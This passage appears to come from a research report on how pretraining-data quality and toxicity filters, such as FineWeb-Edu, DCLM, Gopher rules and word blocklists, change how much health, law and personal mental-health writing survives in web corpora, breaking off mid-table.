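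Developers seem to have stopped using these particular scores. When the *DataComp-LM* team compared several methods, a word-based classifier produced better models than perplexity did, and the *Olmo 3* classifier favours text like ELI5 instead. However, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that rewriting pages in a Wikipedia-like style still raised their average score under three newer classifiers meant to measure educational value.

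### How AboutMe compared the filters

Lucy and colleagues studied whose writing such filters remove. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English-language websites with an "about" page, and randomly selected one other page from each site. They used the "about" page to identify who ran the site and applied the filters to the other page.

A program sorted the sites into 50 topic clusters by the words on their "about" pages. Each cluster is named after its most typical words, such as "law, legal, firm" or "health, care, mental". A classifier separated 7.7 million organisations from 2.6 million individuals. Another model found the roles individuals gave themselves, as in "I am a designer and mother", and the analysis covered the 780 roles that appeared at least 1,000 times.

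Six of the ten filters measure quality: the Gopher rules, Wikipedia perplexity, and four GPT-3-style classifiers with different reference corpora. The classifiers reuse code that Gururangan and colleagues wrote for a study of school newspapers. The remaining four filters detect English and tended to give lower scores to sites from Asia.

The Gopher rules set their own thresholds, but the other filters only produce a score, and developers have used many different thresholds. Lucy and colleagues therefore tried both keeping only the top 10 percent of pages and removing only the bottom 10 percent for each of these filters. This wasn't possible for two of the English detectors because they gave so many pages the same score. Keeping the top 10 percent is much stricter than keeping the top third, but less strict than the Pile's filter would have been with alpha set to 9.

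For perplexity, the top tenth lay below about 268 and the bottom tenth above about 2,226. The paper's table of cut-offs reverses these two numbers. This is almost certainly an error, because the topics that survived are the ones with Wikipedia-like prose.

### Results by topic

The Gopher rules removed 19 percent of pages from the law cluster, which tied with a cluster of personal blogs for the lowest rate of any topic. They removed 21 percent from each of the "dr, medical, patients" and "health, care, mental" clusters, and 47 percent from fashion. The rate across all sites was about 28 percent, calculated from the separate rates for individuals and organisations.

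Pages most often failed the length rule, mainly because they were too short. Among law pages, 13 percent broke the length rule, 9 percent broke a repetition rule and 5 percent had too few common words. Among fashion pages, the figures were 33, 25 and 20 percent. Shops post pictures with a few words beneath them, while law firms need sentences to explain their services. Many pages broke more than one rule, so the failure rates for the separate rules add up to 49 percent over the whole dataset, far more than the share of pages removed.

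These differences hardly change the overall mixture. Going by the published removal rates, the Gopher rules would raise law from 1.4 to about 1.6 percent of pages and the "health, care, mental" cluster from 1.8 to about 2.0 percent.

Keeping the top tenth of pages by Wikipedia perplexity had a much larger effect. This filter keeps 10 percent of pages overall, but it kept 24 percent of law pages, the highest rate for any topic, which raised law's share of the pages from 1.4 to 3.5 percent. It kept 16 percent of pages in the medical cluster, whose share rose from 2.0 to 3.1 percent. Law also ranked first in a regression that controlled for page length, region and whether the owner was an individual or an organisation, so longer pages don't explain its lead. But topic and these other factors together accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in perplexity scores, so two pages from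 the same law firm can easily score very differently.

The classifiers gave different results. Lucy and colleagues list only the ten most-kept topics for each filter, so a topic that isn't listed can't have been kept more than the tenth. Where no exact figure is available, the table gives the tenth topic's figure as an upper limit.

| Method and reference corpus | Most-kept topics | Law kept | Medical kept |
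|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | Law 24%, research 20% | 24% | 16% |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | Research 26%, film 25% | 18% | at most 14% |
| Classifier, Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (as for GPT-3) | News 27%, film 24% | at most 16% | at most 16% |
| Classifier, Reddit-linked pages (as for the Pile) | News 32%, writing 20% | at most 15% | at most 15% |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia (as for Meta's LLaMA) | News 28%, film 23% | at most 14% | at most 14% |

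Using Reddit-linked pages as the reference corpus would have more than tripled the share of news, from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. Even the two filters based on Wikipedia alone ranked the topics quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.38. This may be because a 5-token model gives higher scores to familiar phrasing, which is common in legal prose, while a word-based classifier responds more to subject matter, and Wikipedia has many articles on films and scientists.

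The "health, care, mental" cluster was not among the ten most-kept or ten most-removed topics for any of these five filters. This suggests that the filters did not strongly favor or disfavor mental-health providers' pages.

### Results by occupation and type of owner

The results for occupations follow those for topics. The Gopher rules removed 16 percent of counsellors' pages and 17 percent of psychotherapists', some of the lowest rates for any role, compared with 42 percent of jewellery designers'. Counsellors' websites tend to describe anxiety, grief and the first session in full paragraphs, which probably explains why so many of their pages passed. The filter that kept the top tenth of pages by perplexity retained 30 percent of law clerks' pages, 26 percent of litigators' and 23 percent of attorneys'.

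All five scoring filters slightly favoured more prestigious occupations, with correlations of about 0.17 to 0.23 between a role's prestige and its average score. Lucy and colleagues also found that when a filter scored an occupation highly, pages that used more of that occupation's vocabulary than usual generally scored even higher. When a filter scored an occupation poorly, the extra vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score. If this holds for lawyers, a page full of legal terms would score higher on the perplexity filter than a plain-language page from the same firm.

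Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages did better than organisations', though they had expected the reverse because organisations can pay editors. The Gopher rules removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Only the limits on symbols and on lines ending in ellipses affected individuals more, and those removed very few pages. When the GPT-3-style classifier kept the top tenth of all pages, it kept 15 percent of individuals' pages and 8 percent of organisations'. This is partly because the organisations include many online shops, but individuals usually scored higher within the same topic too. The exception was the classifier trained on pages cited by Wikipedia.

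This is some evidence against the idea that quality filters simply remove personal writing. But the individuals in AboutMe run their own websites, and the largest group work in the arts, design, entertainment, sports or media, so many write for an audience. Pages by people in some less professional roles were removed more often. When the classifier trained on Wikipedia removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it removed about 19 percent of those by people who called themselves "mama" or "mommy", nearly twice the average.

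### Whose writing is missing from AboutMe

The law cluster consists largely of law firms, as its third keyword suggests, and the counsellors and psychotherapists are advertising or explaining their work. AboutMe is therefore good evidence that these filters keep the writing of people who provide legal and psychological services. It provides little evidence about the writing of their clients and patients, most of whom don't have websites about their legal or psychological problems.

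The sample also includes only one page from each website, so a support forum with a million threads would count once, as would a court's archive of judgments. The clusters describe the site's owner, so a patient's post on a clinic's message board would count as the clinic's page.

Statutes and judgments could easily fare worse than law-firm pages. They repeat defined terms, and a consolidated code published on a single page could exceed 100,000 words. A sentencing table, like a table of drug doses, could fail the rule that 80 percent of words must contain a letter. Formal legal prose might score well on Wikipedia perplexity, though. Lucy and colleagues didn't test statutes or judgments separately, and they ran each filter on its own rather than in sequence. The most direct evidence about patients and tenants who write the way they talk is still the remark by Wenzek and colleagues that such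 text turned up in the worst third, but they didn't count how much.

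## Educational-value and instruction-similarity classifiers

In 2024, two groups published quality classifiers that don't use Wikipedia as the model of good writing. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which the company Hugging Face released with the corpus of the same name, estimates how useful a page would be for teaching. The DCLM classifier, from the *DataComp-LM* project, measures how closely a page resembles chatbot answers and popular explanations on Reddit. Wettig and colleagues ran both on the 200-billion-token corpus they had sorted by topic and format, which makes it possible to measure how each filter changes the amount of health and law text.

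### The FineWeb-Edu classifier

Hugging Face started from FineWeb, a cleaned corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. As *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains, the company had a large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, score 460,000 random pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Llama built up the score one point at a time and then justified the total in up to 100 words. These are the criteria in the prompt, partly in its own words:

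| Point | What the page needs |
|---|---|
| First | "some basic information relevant to educational topics", even among adverts |
| Second | "certain elements pertinent to education", though it may be superficial or disorganised |
| Third | coherent text that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula", like a basic tutorial |
| Fourth | a clear style and useful content "for a level not higher than grade school" |
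| Fifth | text "perfectly suited for teaching either at primary school or grade school" |

In the opening lines of the prompt, Hugging Face asks Llama whether a page could help with "teaching from primary school to grade school levels", and the paper describes the target as grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Hugging Face chose this level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

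The grade-school limit is looser in practice. The company kept every page that scored at least 3, and the third criterion explicitly allows concepts too hard for grade-school students, so a clear introduction to bail or bipolar disorder could pass. Research papers often pass too. When Wettig and colleagues used this classifier to select the highest-scoring pages in their corpus, the selection included more than half of the corpus's academic writing.

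Llama was too expensive to run on all of FineWeb, so Hugging Face trained a small model to predict its scores. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a regression trained on 410,000 of Llama's scores predicts the page's score from those numbers. On 50,000 other pages, the small model's decisions to keep or drop a page matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.82. It is much worse at reproducing the exact score. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), a paper on an Arabic model, reports that its F1 averages 0.50 across the individual scores.

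The embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. A long judgment would presumably be scored only on its opening, and the opening explains very little.

Llama's own scores may also be too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students rate each of 100 pages with the same criteria, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most when the text was rewritten in a Wikipedia-like style, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. In a separate random sample, that rewriting raised about 6 or 7 percent of pages over the threshold of 3 (the paper gives both figures). So a patient's account of panic attacks might pass or fail partly because of how encyclopedic it sounds.

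The finished FineWeb-Edu corpus has 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent of FineWeb.

### The DCLM classifier

The DCLM classifier is a simpler program, built with a tool called fastText, that judges a page by its words and short word sequences. *DataComp-LM* trained it on about 400,000 texts, half labelled good and half poor. The good half consisted of 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and posts from the Reddit forum ELI5. Each ELI5 example paired a question with its top-voted answer. *DataComp-LM* excluded questions with fewer than three comments or without a reasonably popular answer.

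The poor half of the training data was a random sample of web pages that had already passed rule-based cleaning, and nobody had judged them to be bad. If the sample included a well-written court judgment, the classifier was trained to treat it as poor text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a classifier trained this way had rated as almost certainly poor, and found that many were well formed and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and perhaps anything not laid out as a question and answer, as poor text.

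To choose a reference corpus, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on pages selected using each candidate. The chatbot and ELI5 texts led to an average score of 41.0 on 22 tests, where 0 means random guessing. A mixture like the one used for GPT-3 led to 37.5, and Wikipedia alone to 35.7. Keeping the top 10 percent of pages also worked better than keeping 15 or 20 percent. One test comes from the American law-school entrance exam, but it consists of logic puzzles that require no knowledge of law. None of the tests is about medicine.

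The classifier is also popular because it is cheap to run. Scoring 15 trillion tokens took Hugging Face 6,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) estimates that a fastText classifier could score the same number in 1,000 hours on one machine with 80 ordinary processors.

### Later corpora and successors

Developers still use the FineWeb-Edu prompt, often with a newly trained small model. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used it to score 500,000 German pages, trained a small model on the results and again kept pages that scored at least 3. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* tried the prompt in both English and Arabic. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) changed the prompt only by adding the page's language.

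Companies have also borrowed the method. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers scored pages for suitability for primary and grade school. They tightened the filter as training went on, keeping the top 50 percent of pages in one late phase and the top 35 percent in the next. In *TBDFILTERING* (2026), Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google used the FineWeb-Edu prompt to choose data for experimental models with the same design as Gemma 3, one of the company's open-weight models. These experiments don't show how Google filters the data for its released models.

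The DCLM recipe has also spread, and developers increasingly combine it with educational scores. *GneissWeb* (IBM, 2025) uses the original DCLM classifier alongside a second one trained on synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) combines highly rated pages, textbook-style material, OpenHermes and ELI5 in a single reference corpus. The *Olmo 3* team also includes ELI5 in its reference corpus, and ranks pages within each topic instead of applying one cut-off to the whole web. Nobody seems to have published the same topic counts for these combined filters, so the figures for the two original classifiers are only a rough guide.

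### How much of each subject the filters keep

Wettig and colleagues took the highest-scoring pages under each classifier until they had 30 billion tokens. Each filter therefore kept 15 percent of the corpus overall. The retention rate for a category follows from its share of the tokens before and after filtering:

retention rate = 15% × (share after filtering / share before filtering)

Health made up 6.5 percent of the 200 billion tokens, or 13 billion. The FineWeb-Edu classifier selected 30 billion tokens, of which 14.3 percent, or about 4.3 billion, were Health. It therefore kept 33 percent of the Health tokens. It kept 11 percent of the Crime & Law tokens, reducing them from 6.2 billion to about 0.66 billion.

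In the table, the shares come from Wettig and colleagues, and the retention rates follow from the formula.

| Category | Share before | Share, FineWeb-Edu | Share, DCLM | Kept, FineWeb-Edu | Kept, DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 33% | 18% |
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 11% | 16% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 4% | 14% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 16% | 24% |
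| Finance & Business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 7% | 12% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 31% | 25% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 11% | 7% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Legal Notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | about 5% | about 3% |

The first five rows are topics and the rest are formats. The retention rates for Legal Notices are approximate because the published shares are so small and are rounded.

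The FineWeb-Edu classifier raises the ratio of Health to Crime & Law text from about 2:1 to more than 6:1, though it discards two-thirds of the Health text, or nearly 9 billion tokens. A subject's share of the final mixture can grow even when the filter removes most of its text.

These shifts may understate what happened in the real FineWeb-Edu corpus. Hugging Face kept about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens, so the 15 percent that Wettig and colleagues kept probably includes some pages that would have fallen below Hugging Face's cut-off. A stricter cut would probably push the balance further in the same direction.

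### Why the filters treat health and law differently

The DCLM classifier kept Health and Crime & Law at almost the same rate, 18 and 16 percent. If legal pages were just worse written or messier than health pages, both filters would probably have penalised them, so the gap under FineWeb-Edu more likely comes from its educational criteria. This explanation and those that follow are inferences, because nobody has tested why the FineWeb-Edu classifier separates the two subjects.

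Schools teach children about the body, diet and disease, but rarely about the rules of evidence or a tenant's right to repairs. Health agencies, hospitals and charities also publish many pages that explain a condition to the public from scratch, which is close to what the third criterion describes. Legal explainers exist too, but much of Crime & Law is probably crime reporting, and FineWeb-Edu kept only 11 percent of news articles. The low figure for law could therefore be mostly due to the removal of news. Wettig and colleagues don't publish how topics and formats combine after filtering, so the effect of topic can't be separated from the effect of format. Comparing the scores of legal and medical explainers in the same format would help to separate them.

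The label also misses a good deal of legal text, because the category rules put legislation under Politics and at least some litigation under Finance & Business. Under FineWeb-Edu, the Politics share held steady and the Finance & Business share fell by about half. The true retention rate for law could be higher or lower than 11 percent, depending on how much legal text those categories contain and how that text scored.

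*The FineWeb Datasets* reports a similar pattern without using these labels. Hugging Face took 50,000 pages from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, grouped them automatically by content and had a language model name the groups. The "Business, Finance, Law" group was noticeably smaller in FineWeb-Edu, while groups on education and history were larger. This makes it less likely that the drop is an artefact of the Crime & Law label, though business pages could account for much of the decrease in the combined group.

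The loss of Legal Notices is easier to explain, because a privacy policy neither teaches a school subject nor answers a question. Chatbot answers and ELI5 threads contain very few privacy policies. Most of these policies repeat each other, so losing 95 percent may do little harm. The real FineWeb-Edu corpus probably contains even fewer Legal Notices, because Hugging Face's cleaning rules had already deleted lines with terms-of-use or cookie-policy statements.

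ELI5's format probably explains the opposite results for comment sections. The DCLM classifier learned to treat ELI5's Reddit threads as good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that DCLM's reference corpus consists mainly of instructions and answered questions, whereas older ones contained encyclopedic or book-style prose. A thread in which someone asks about custody and gets a full answer could score high under DCLM and low under FineWeb-Edu.

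### First-person writing about mental health

The table doesn't show either filter's effect on patients' own accounts of mental illness, because these are scattered across several topics and formats. The closest evidence is that FineWeb-Edu kept 31 percent of Nonfiction Writing, which includes memoirs and essays by professional writers, and 11 percent of Personal Blog. If mental-health writing follows this pattern, a journalist's essay about depression is about three times as likely to be kept as a patient's blog post about it.

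If topic and format affect the score independently, the filter would keep roughly 23 percent of blog posts about health (33 percent × 10.6 / 15), about 17 percent of comment threads about health, and about 3 percent of blog posts labelled Social Life. On these figures, the widower's post about antidepressants has roughly a one-in-four chance of being kept, and his post about the first Christmas without his wife has about one chance in 35.

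The assumption may well overstate how much patient writing the filter kept, because the extra Health text could consist entirely of articles by professionals. If blogs and comment sections are as common within Health as in the rest of the corpus, they account for about 4 billion of its 13 billion tokens. The other 9 billion are more than enough to supply the 4.3 billion that the filter kept. The filter could therefore have removed every blog post and comment about health without changing the published shares.

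Hugging Face's *The FineWeb Datasets* provides some indirect evidence from trained models. It compares models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu by their perplexity on different kinds of text (lower is better).

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, self care | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| Wikipedia, public health | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Wikipedia, human medicine | 12.0 | 13.4 |
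| Research papers (peS2o) | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The models trained on educational text were better at predicting research papers and most health-related Wikipedia text, except for text on human medicine. They were considerably worse at predicting Reddit posts and even worse at predicting tweets, especially those in African American Language (AAL), the variety of English used by many African Americans. The Reddit sample covers all subjects, so it doesn't measure performance on support forums directly. But people write in much the same way on support forums as elsewhere on Reddit, so a model that has become worse at predicting Reddit posts in general has probably become worse at predicting support forum posts too.

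DCLM looks like the better filter for this kind of writing, since it kept 17 percent of personal blogs and 22 percent of comment sections. But its examples of good Reddit threads all came from a forum for explanations. A thread of replies like "same here" and "thinking of you" may score poorly because it explains nothing, even if the people in it found it helpful.

### The case for the filters

Developers use these classifiers because they improve models' test scores. Wettig and colleagues trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters on each 30-billion-token selection and on a random sample from the same corpus, then tested them on nine sets of questions. The average score was 51.6 percent with random pages, 54.2 percent with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1 percent with DCLM. In Hugging Face's own experiment, which trained a slightly larger model on 350 billion tokens, filtering raised the score from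 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and psychology. A gain of this size would be less likely if filtering had badly damaged knowledge of those subjects, though the MMLU average could rise even if the law score fell.

The gains are uneven, however. Two of the nine tests, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, use science questions from school exams for grades 3 to 9, which are close to the kind of text the FineWeb-Edu prompt was designed to find. The FineWeb-Edu model gained 9.7 and 8.3 points on them. Without those two tests, its average gain shrinks from 2.6 points to about 0.8, while DCLM's shrinks from 3.5 to about 2.3. On Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 2 points lower than the one trained on random pages. A 2-point difference between two small models could easily be chance, so it is weak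 evidence that the loss of Social Life text lowered the score.

Wettig and colleagues then asked how much of the benefit came from the mix of topics and formats alone. They measured the share of each topic and format in each filter's selection and built new training sets with the same shares. Within each category, they picked pages at random instead of by score. For example, if a filter's selection was 14.3 percent Health, so was the new set, but its Health pages were not chosen by score.

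| Training set | Average score | Share of the filter's gain | Perplexity on ordinary web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6 | – | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu proportions, random pages | 53.8 | 84% | 12.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 100% | 14.7 |
| DCLM proportions, random pages | 52.8 | 35% | 12.5 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 100% | 14.0 |

For FineWeb-Edu, copying only the combined proportions of topics and formats produced 84 percent of the filter's gain on these tests. Copying only the topic shares recovered 29 percent, and copying only the format shares recovered 33 percent. The experiment didn't vary one category at a time, so the results don't establish whether cutting Crime & Law was useful. The benefit may have come almost entirely from other changes, such as the near-quadrupling of Science & Technology.

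DCLM's category proportions recovered only 35 percent of the gain, so most of the benefit came from which pages the filter chose within each category. For law, too, which pages it chose may matter more than how many it kept. The filter kept 16 percent of Crime & Law, about the average, but nobody has reported whether those pages were statutes, explainers or arguments about a celebrity trial.

The last column of the table, which is also relevant to patients' writing, shows that both filters made the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Copying the FineWeb-Edu proportions raised perplexity less than a third as much and kept most of the gain in test scores. A developer could apparently get much of the benefit by choosing the balance of subjects and formats, without discarding so many kinds of page within each category. The models were small, and Wettig and colleagues say it is uncertain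 how well such mixtures carry over to larger ones.

### What a quality score measures

Researchers at Apple have questioned whether these scores measure quality. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025, presented at ICML 2026), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues studied classifiers that, like DCLM's, learn to distinguish a reference corpus from ordinary web pages.

Developers usually assume that such a filter finds web pages similar to the reference corpus. But a perfect classifier of this kind would give a page the score

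score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))

where the two terms are how common that kind of page is in the reference corpus and on the web. Take an invented case in which explanations of tenants' rights make up 1 percent of the reference corpus and 0.1 percent of the web. They score 1 / 1.1, or 0.91. Recipes make up 4 percent of both, so they score 0.5. The filter ranks the tenancy pages far above the recipes, although the reference corpus contains four times as many recipes. To score well, a page has to be unusual for the web as well as typical of the reference corpus.

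Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections. Scores on a school science test generally rose as the filter became stricter. For most reference corpora, though, the models got better at predicting the reference text at first and then got worse. For two of them, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. When the researchers divided one reference corpus into tenths by score, only the parts least like ordinary web text became steadily easier to predict as the filter became stricter, so the classifier was in effect favoring only some of its own examples of good text.

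In another experiment, they found that using a good reference corpus to select web pages worked better than training on the corpus itself. They built the corpus with a filter, and a model trained on it reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They then used the corpus as the standard for a second filter, and a model trained on the top 1 percent of web pages reached 53.8 percent.

The paper also proposes a stricter test of quality. If one set of text is really better than another, a model trained on the better set should do at least as well on the worse set as a model trained on the worse set. When the researchers damaged pages by shuffling their words, models trained on less damaged text usually did better even on the more damaged text. Text ranked by quality scores did not show this pattern. The paper concludes that developers should see this kind of filtering only as a way to match training text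 to the tests they use, and that it is mainly useful for removing bad pages, not for finding a small set of excellent ones.

The analysis applies most directly to DCLM. The formula doesn't describe FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier learns from scores that Llama assigned rather than from a comparison between two collections. For support forums, the result on low-scoring text matters most. Discarding shuffled pages makes sense because a model learns more from intact ones, even about shuffled pages. Nait Saada and colleagues found no comparable reason to discard a page just for scoring poorly, which suggests that a model can't make up for missing forum posts by training on more of the articles that a filter scores highly.

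## Toxicity and safety filters on text about suicide, abuse and crime

Quality classifiers are poor at removing harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, built two quality classifiers like GPT-3's and ran them on sentences from Common Crawl. The one trained on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences, but only about 10 percent of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 45 percent of all sentences and 31 percent of the flagged ones. Developers who want to exclude harmful text therefore need a separate filter.

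Such filters can also remove text that discusses harm without encouraging it. The test cases below are three imaginary pages: a charity's page on suicide prevention, a woman's account of childhood sexual abuse, and an appeal court's judgment in a rape case. Nobody seems to have measured how often real filters remove pages like these, so the outcomes described here are inferences from how the filters work.

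### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter checks each page against a list of banned words. Google researchers made the C4 corpus from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and they removed every page that contained even one word on their list.

The list came from the image library Shutterstock, which used it to keep embarrassing words out of search suggestions. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* gives the company's test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" According to *Content Moderation*, a guide from the moderation company Sightengine, the list has 403 entries, mostly about sex. An older copy, *swearWords.json*, has about 340. This copy may differ from the version used for C4, but it gives a good idea of which legal and clinical words could trigger the filter.

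| Kind of word | On the older list | Not on the older list |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | rape, rapist, incest, sodomy, grope, voyeur, paedophile, pornography | raped, sexual assault, homicide, stalking, domestic violence |
| Clinical | genitals, penis, vagina, rectum, semen, intercourse, ejaculation, orgasm | self-harm, overdose, depression, anorexia, addiction |
| Everyday | sex, suck, snatch, tied up, xx | kill, die, hurt |

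The list includes "suicide" only in "suicide girls", the name of a pin-up site, and "murder" only in "how to murder". The charity's page would therefore probably pass, unless it gave suicide rates by age and sex. A leaflet on antidepressants could fail because it lists sexual side effects, and a support thread could fail because someone signs off with "xx", as many British people do.

If the filter matches whole words, the woman's account might pass with "he raped me" but not with "the rape". The filter would almost certainly remove the judgment. England's Sexual Offences Act 2003 defines rape with the words "penis", "vagina" and "anus", so the filter would remove the Act and any page that quotes the definition. It causes a similar problem for American employment law, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination on the basis of "sex".

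Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8 percent of pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion), because the removed pages were longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages.

Long pages are more vulnerable because they have more chances to include a listed word. If each word has a probability p of being on the list, a page of n words is removed with probability

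chance of removal = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each word independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of causing a filter to remove the whole document, a 400-word page would have a 4 percent chance of removal and a 10,000-word judgment would have a 63 percent chance.

Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31 percent were in clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or legal and political documents. The researchers don't give the sizes of these other clusters, and some of their pages may have been offensive. They recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora.

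Other lists ban even more ordinary words. *cmu bad words*, a copy of a list hosted at Carnegie Mellon University, includes "heroin", "herpes", "HIV", "homicide", "hostage" and "illegal". Few pages about criminal law could avoid all of them. The company Cohere used an adapted version of this list in the experiments for *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021), though the adapted version omitted some identity terms and may have omitted other words too.

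### Classifiers trained on rude comments

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled online comments instead of using a fixed list of words. Perspective API, a Google service for moderating online discussions, is the best-known example. Ngo and colleagues give its definition of toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Soldaini and colleagues trained their toxicity filters for Dolma on comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective.

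None of the three test pages is toxic by that definition. But a classifier that processes only a sentence or short passage can easily mistake a quoted threat for one the writer is making. The judgment may quote what the defendant shouted at the victim, and the woman may repeat what her abuser called her. Because the Dolma filters remove individual sentences, the judgment might stay in the corpus without the threat that proved the case. The charity's page is probably the least likely of the three to be filtered, since the charity has little reason to quote abuse.

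Stranisci and Hardmeier tested Perspective, the Dolma hate filter and profanity-check, a program used to filter the Pile, on sentences from five samples of about 100,000 web pages each. Each of the three removed less than 1 percent of the mentions of people, while Shutterstock's word list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 percent, depending on the group mentioned. The list's most frequent match was "dick". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of these matches were probably the name Dick.

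The classifiers also disagreed about what to remove. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the Dolma filter 2,649. The other two also flagged most of the sentences that Perspective did, but profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that the Dolma filter did. Whether the woman's account loses a sentence could therefore depend on which program the developer chose. The test doesn't measure that risk directly, because it covered only people with Wikipedia entries, and few victims of abuse have one.

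### Classifiers that judge intent

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tries to separate pages that discuss harm from pages that promote it. It labels each page as safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. A safe page has nothing to do with harm, a topical page discusses it neutrally or helpfully, and a toxic page encourages or spreads it.

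The self-inflicted harm category includes suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. Recovery programmes and clinical guidelines are classed as topical, and pages that romanticise suicide as toxic. The charity's page is clearly topical. Personal accounts are harder to place because they appear in neither description. Mendu and colleagues report that extreme dieting and "suicidal ideation" account for 91 percent of toxic cases in this category. Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for thinking about suicide, so the toxic label may cover pages where people are only describing their own thoughts.

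The researchers wrote a long prompt, called TTP, that has OpenAI's GPT-4o assign the labels. It contains guidelines, worked examples and an instruction to reason before answering. To test it, they first used a broader prompt to narrow 1 million web pages to about 50,000 that might involve harm. They sampled from these, added some unrelated pages, and had two in-house experts label the resulting 491 pages.

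Only 12 of the 491 pages were toxic in the self-harm category. TTP had a recall of 0.83 on them and a precision of 0.59, its lowest in any category, which corresponds to 10 correct pages out of 17 flagged. With so few pages, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 95 percent. The researchers also say they refined the prompt to improve its performance on this dataset, so the results may overstate how well it works on other text.

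Mendu and colleagues then trained HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters, on 253,000 pages labelled by TTP and tested it on about 14,000 more. Its precision and recall on toxic self-harm pages were both 0.88.

These figures are better than TTP's, but they measure agreement with TTP rather than with the experts. Of every 100 pages HarmFormer flags, TTP would also flag 88. If the experts would judge 59 percent of those 88 toxic, that makes about 52 toxic pages. The experts might also judge some, all or none of the other 12 toxic, so on that assumption HarmFormer's precision by human standards is between 52 and 64 percent.

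Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were what Mendu and colleagues call "reporting" pages, which describe a harmful incident or statement without endorsing it. The researchers traced part of the problem to TTP, which confused the same cases, and they also blamed reporting pages for TTP's weak results on hate and violence. The rape judgment is at risk of the same error, since a criminal judgment largely reports what one person did or said to another. However, HarmFormer processes at most 1,024 tokens, so a judgment that opens with procedure might pass if the facts come after that limit.

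The newer classifiers catch more harmful text. Across all categories in the 491-page test, TTP had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.87, compared with 0.51 and 0.80 for Perspective. Perspective's main weakness in this test was that it missed about half of the harmful pages.

On 1,680 short texts from a public OpenAI test set, the newer classifiers caught more harmful texts but also raised more false alarms. HarmFormer had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.64, compared with 0.55 and 0.82 for Perspective. TTP's results depend heavily on the model that runs it. Its recall on the 491 pages fell to 0.55 when Gemini 2 Flash replaced GPT-4o, and to 0.23 with Gemma 2, a smaller open model.

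### How common self-harm pages are

Mendu and colleagues used TTP to label 1 million pages from each of three corpora. The table gives the share of pages with each label.

| Corpus | Toxic, self-harm | Topical, self-harm | Toxic, any category | Topical, any category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
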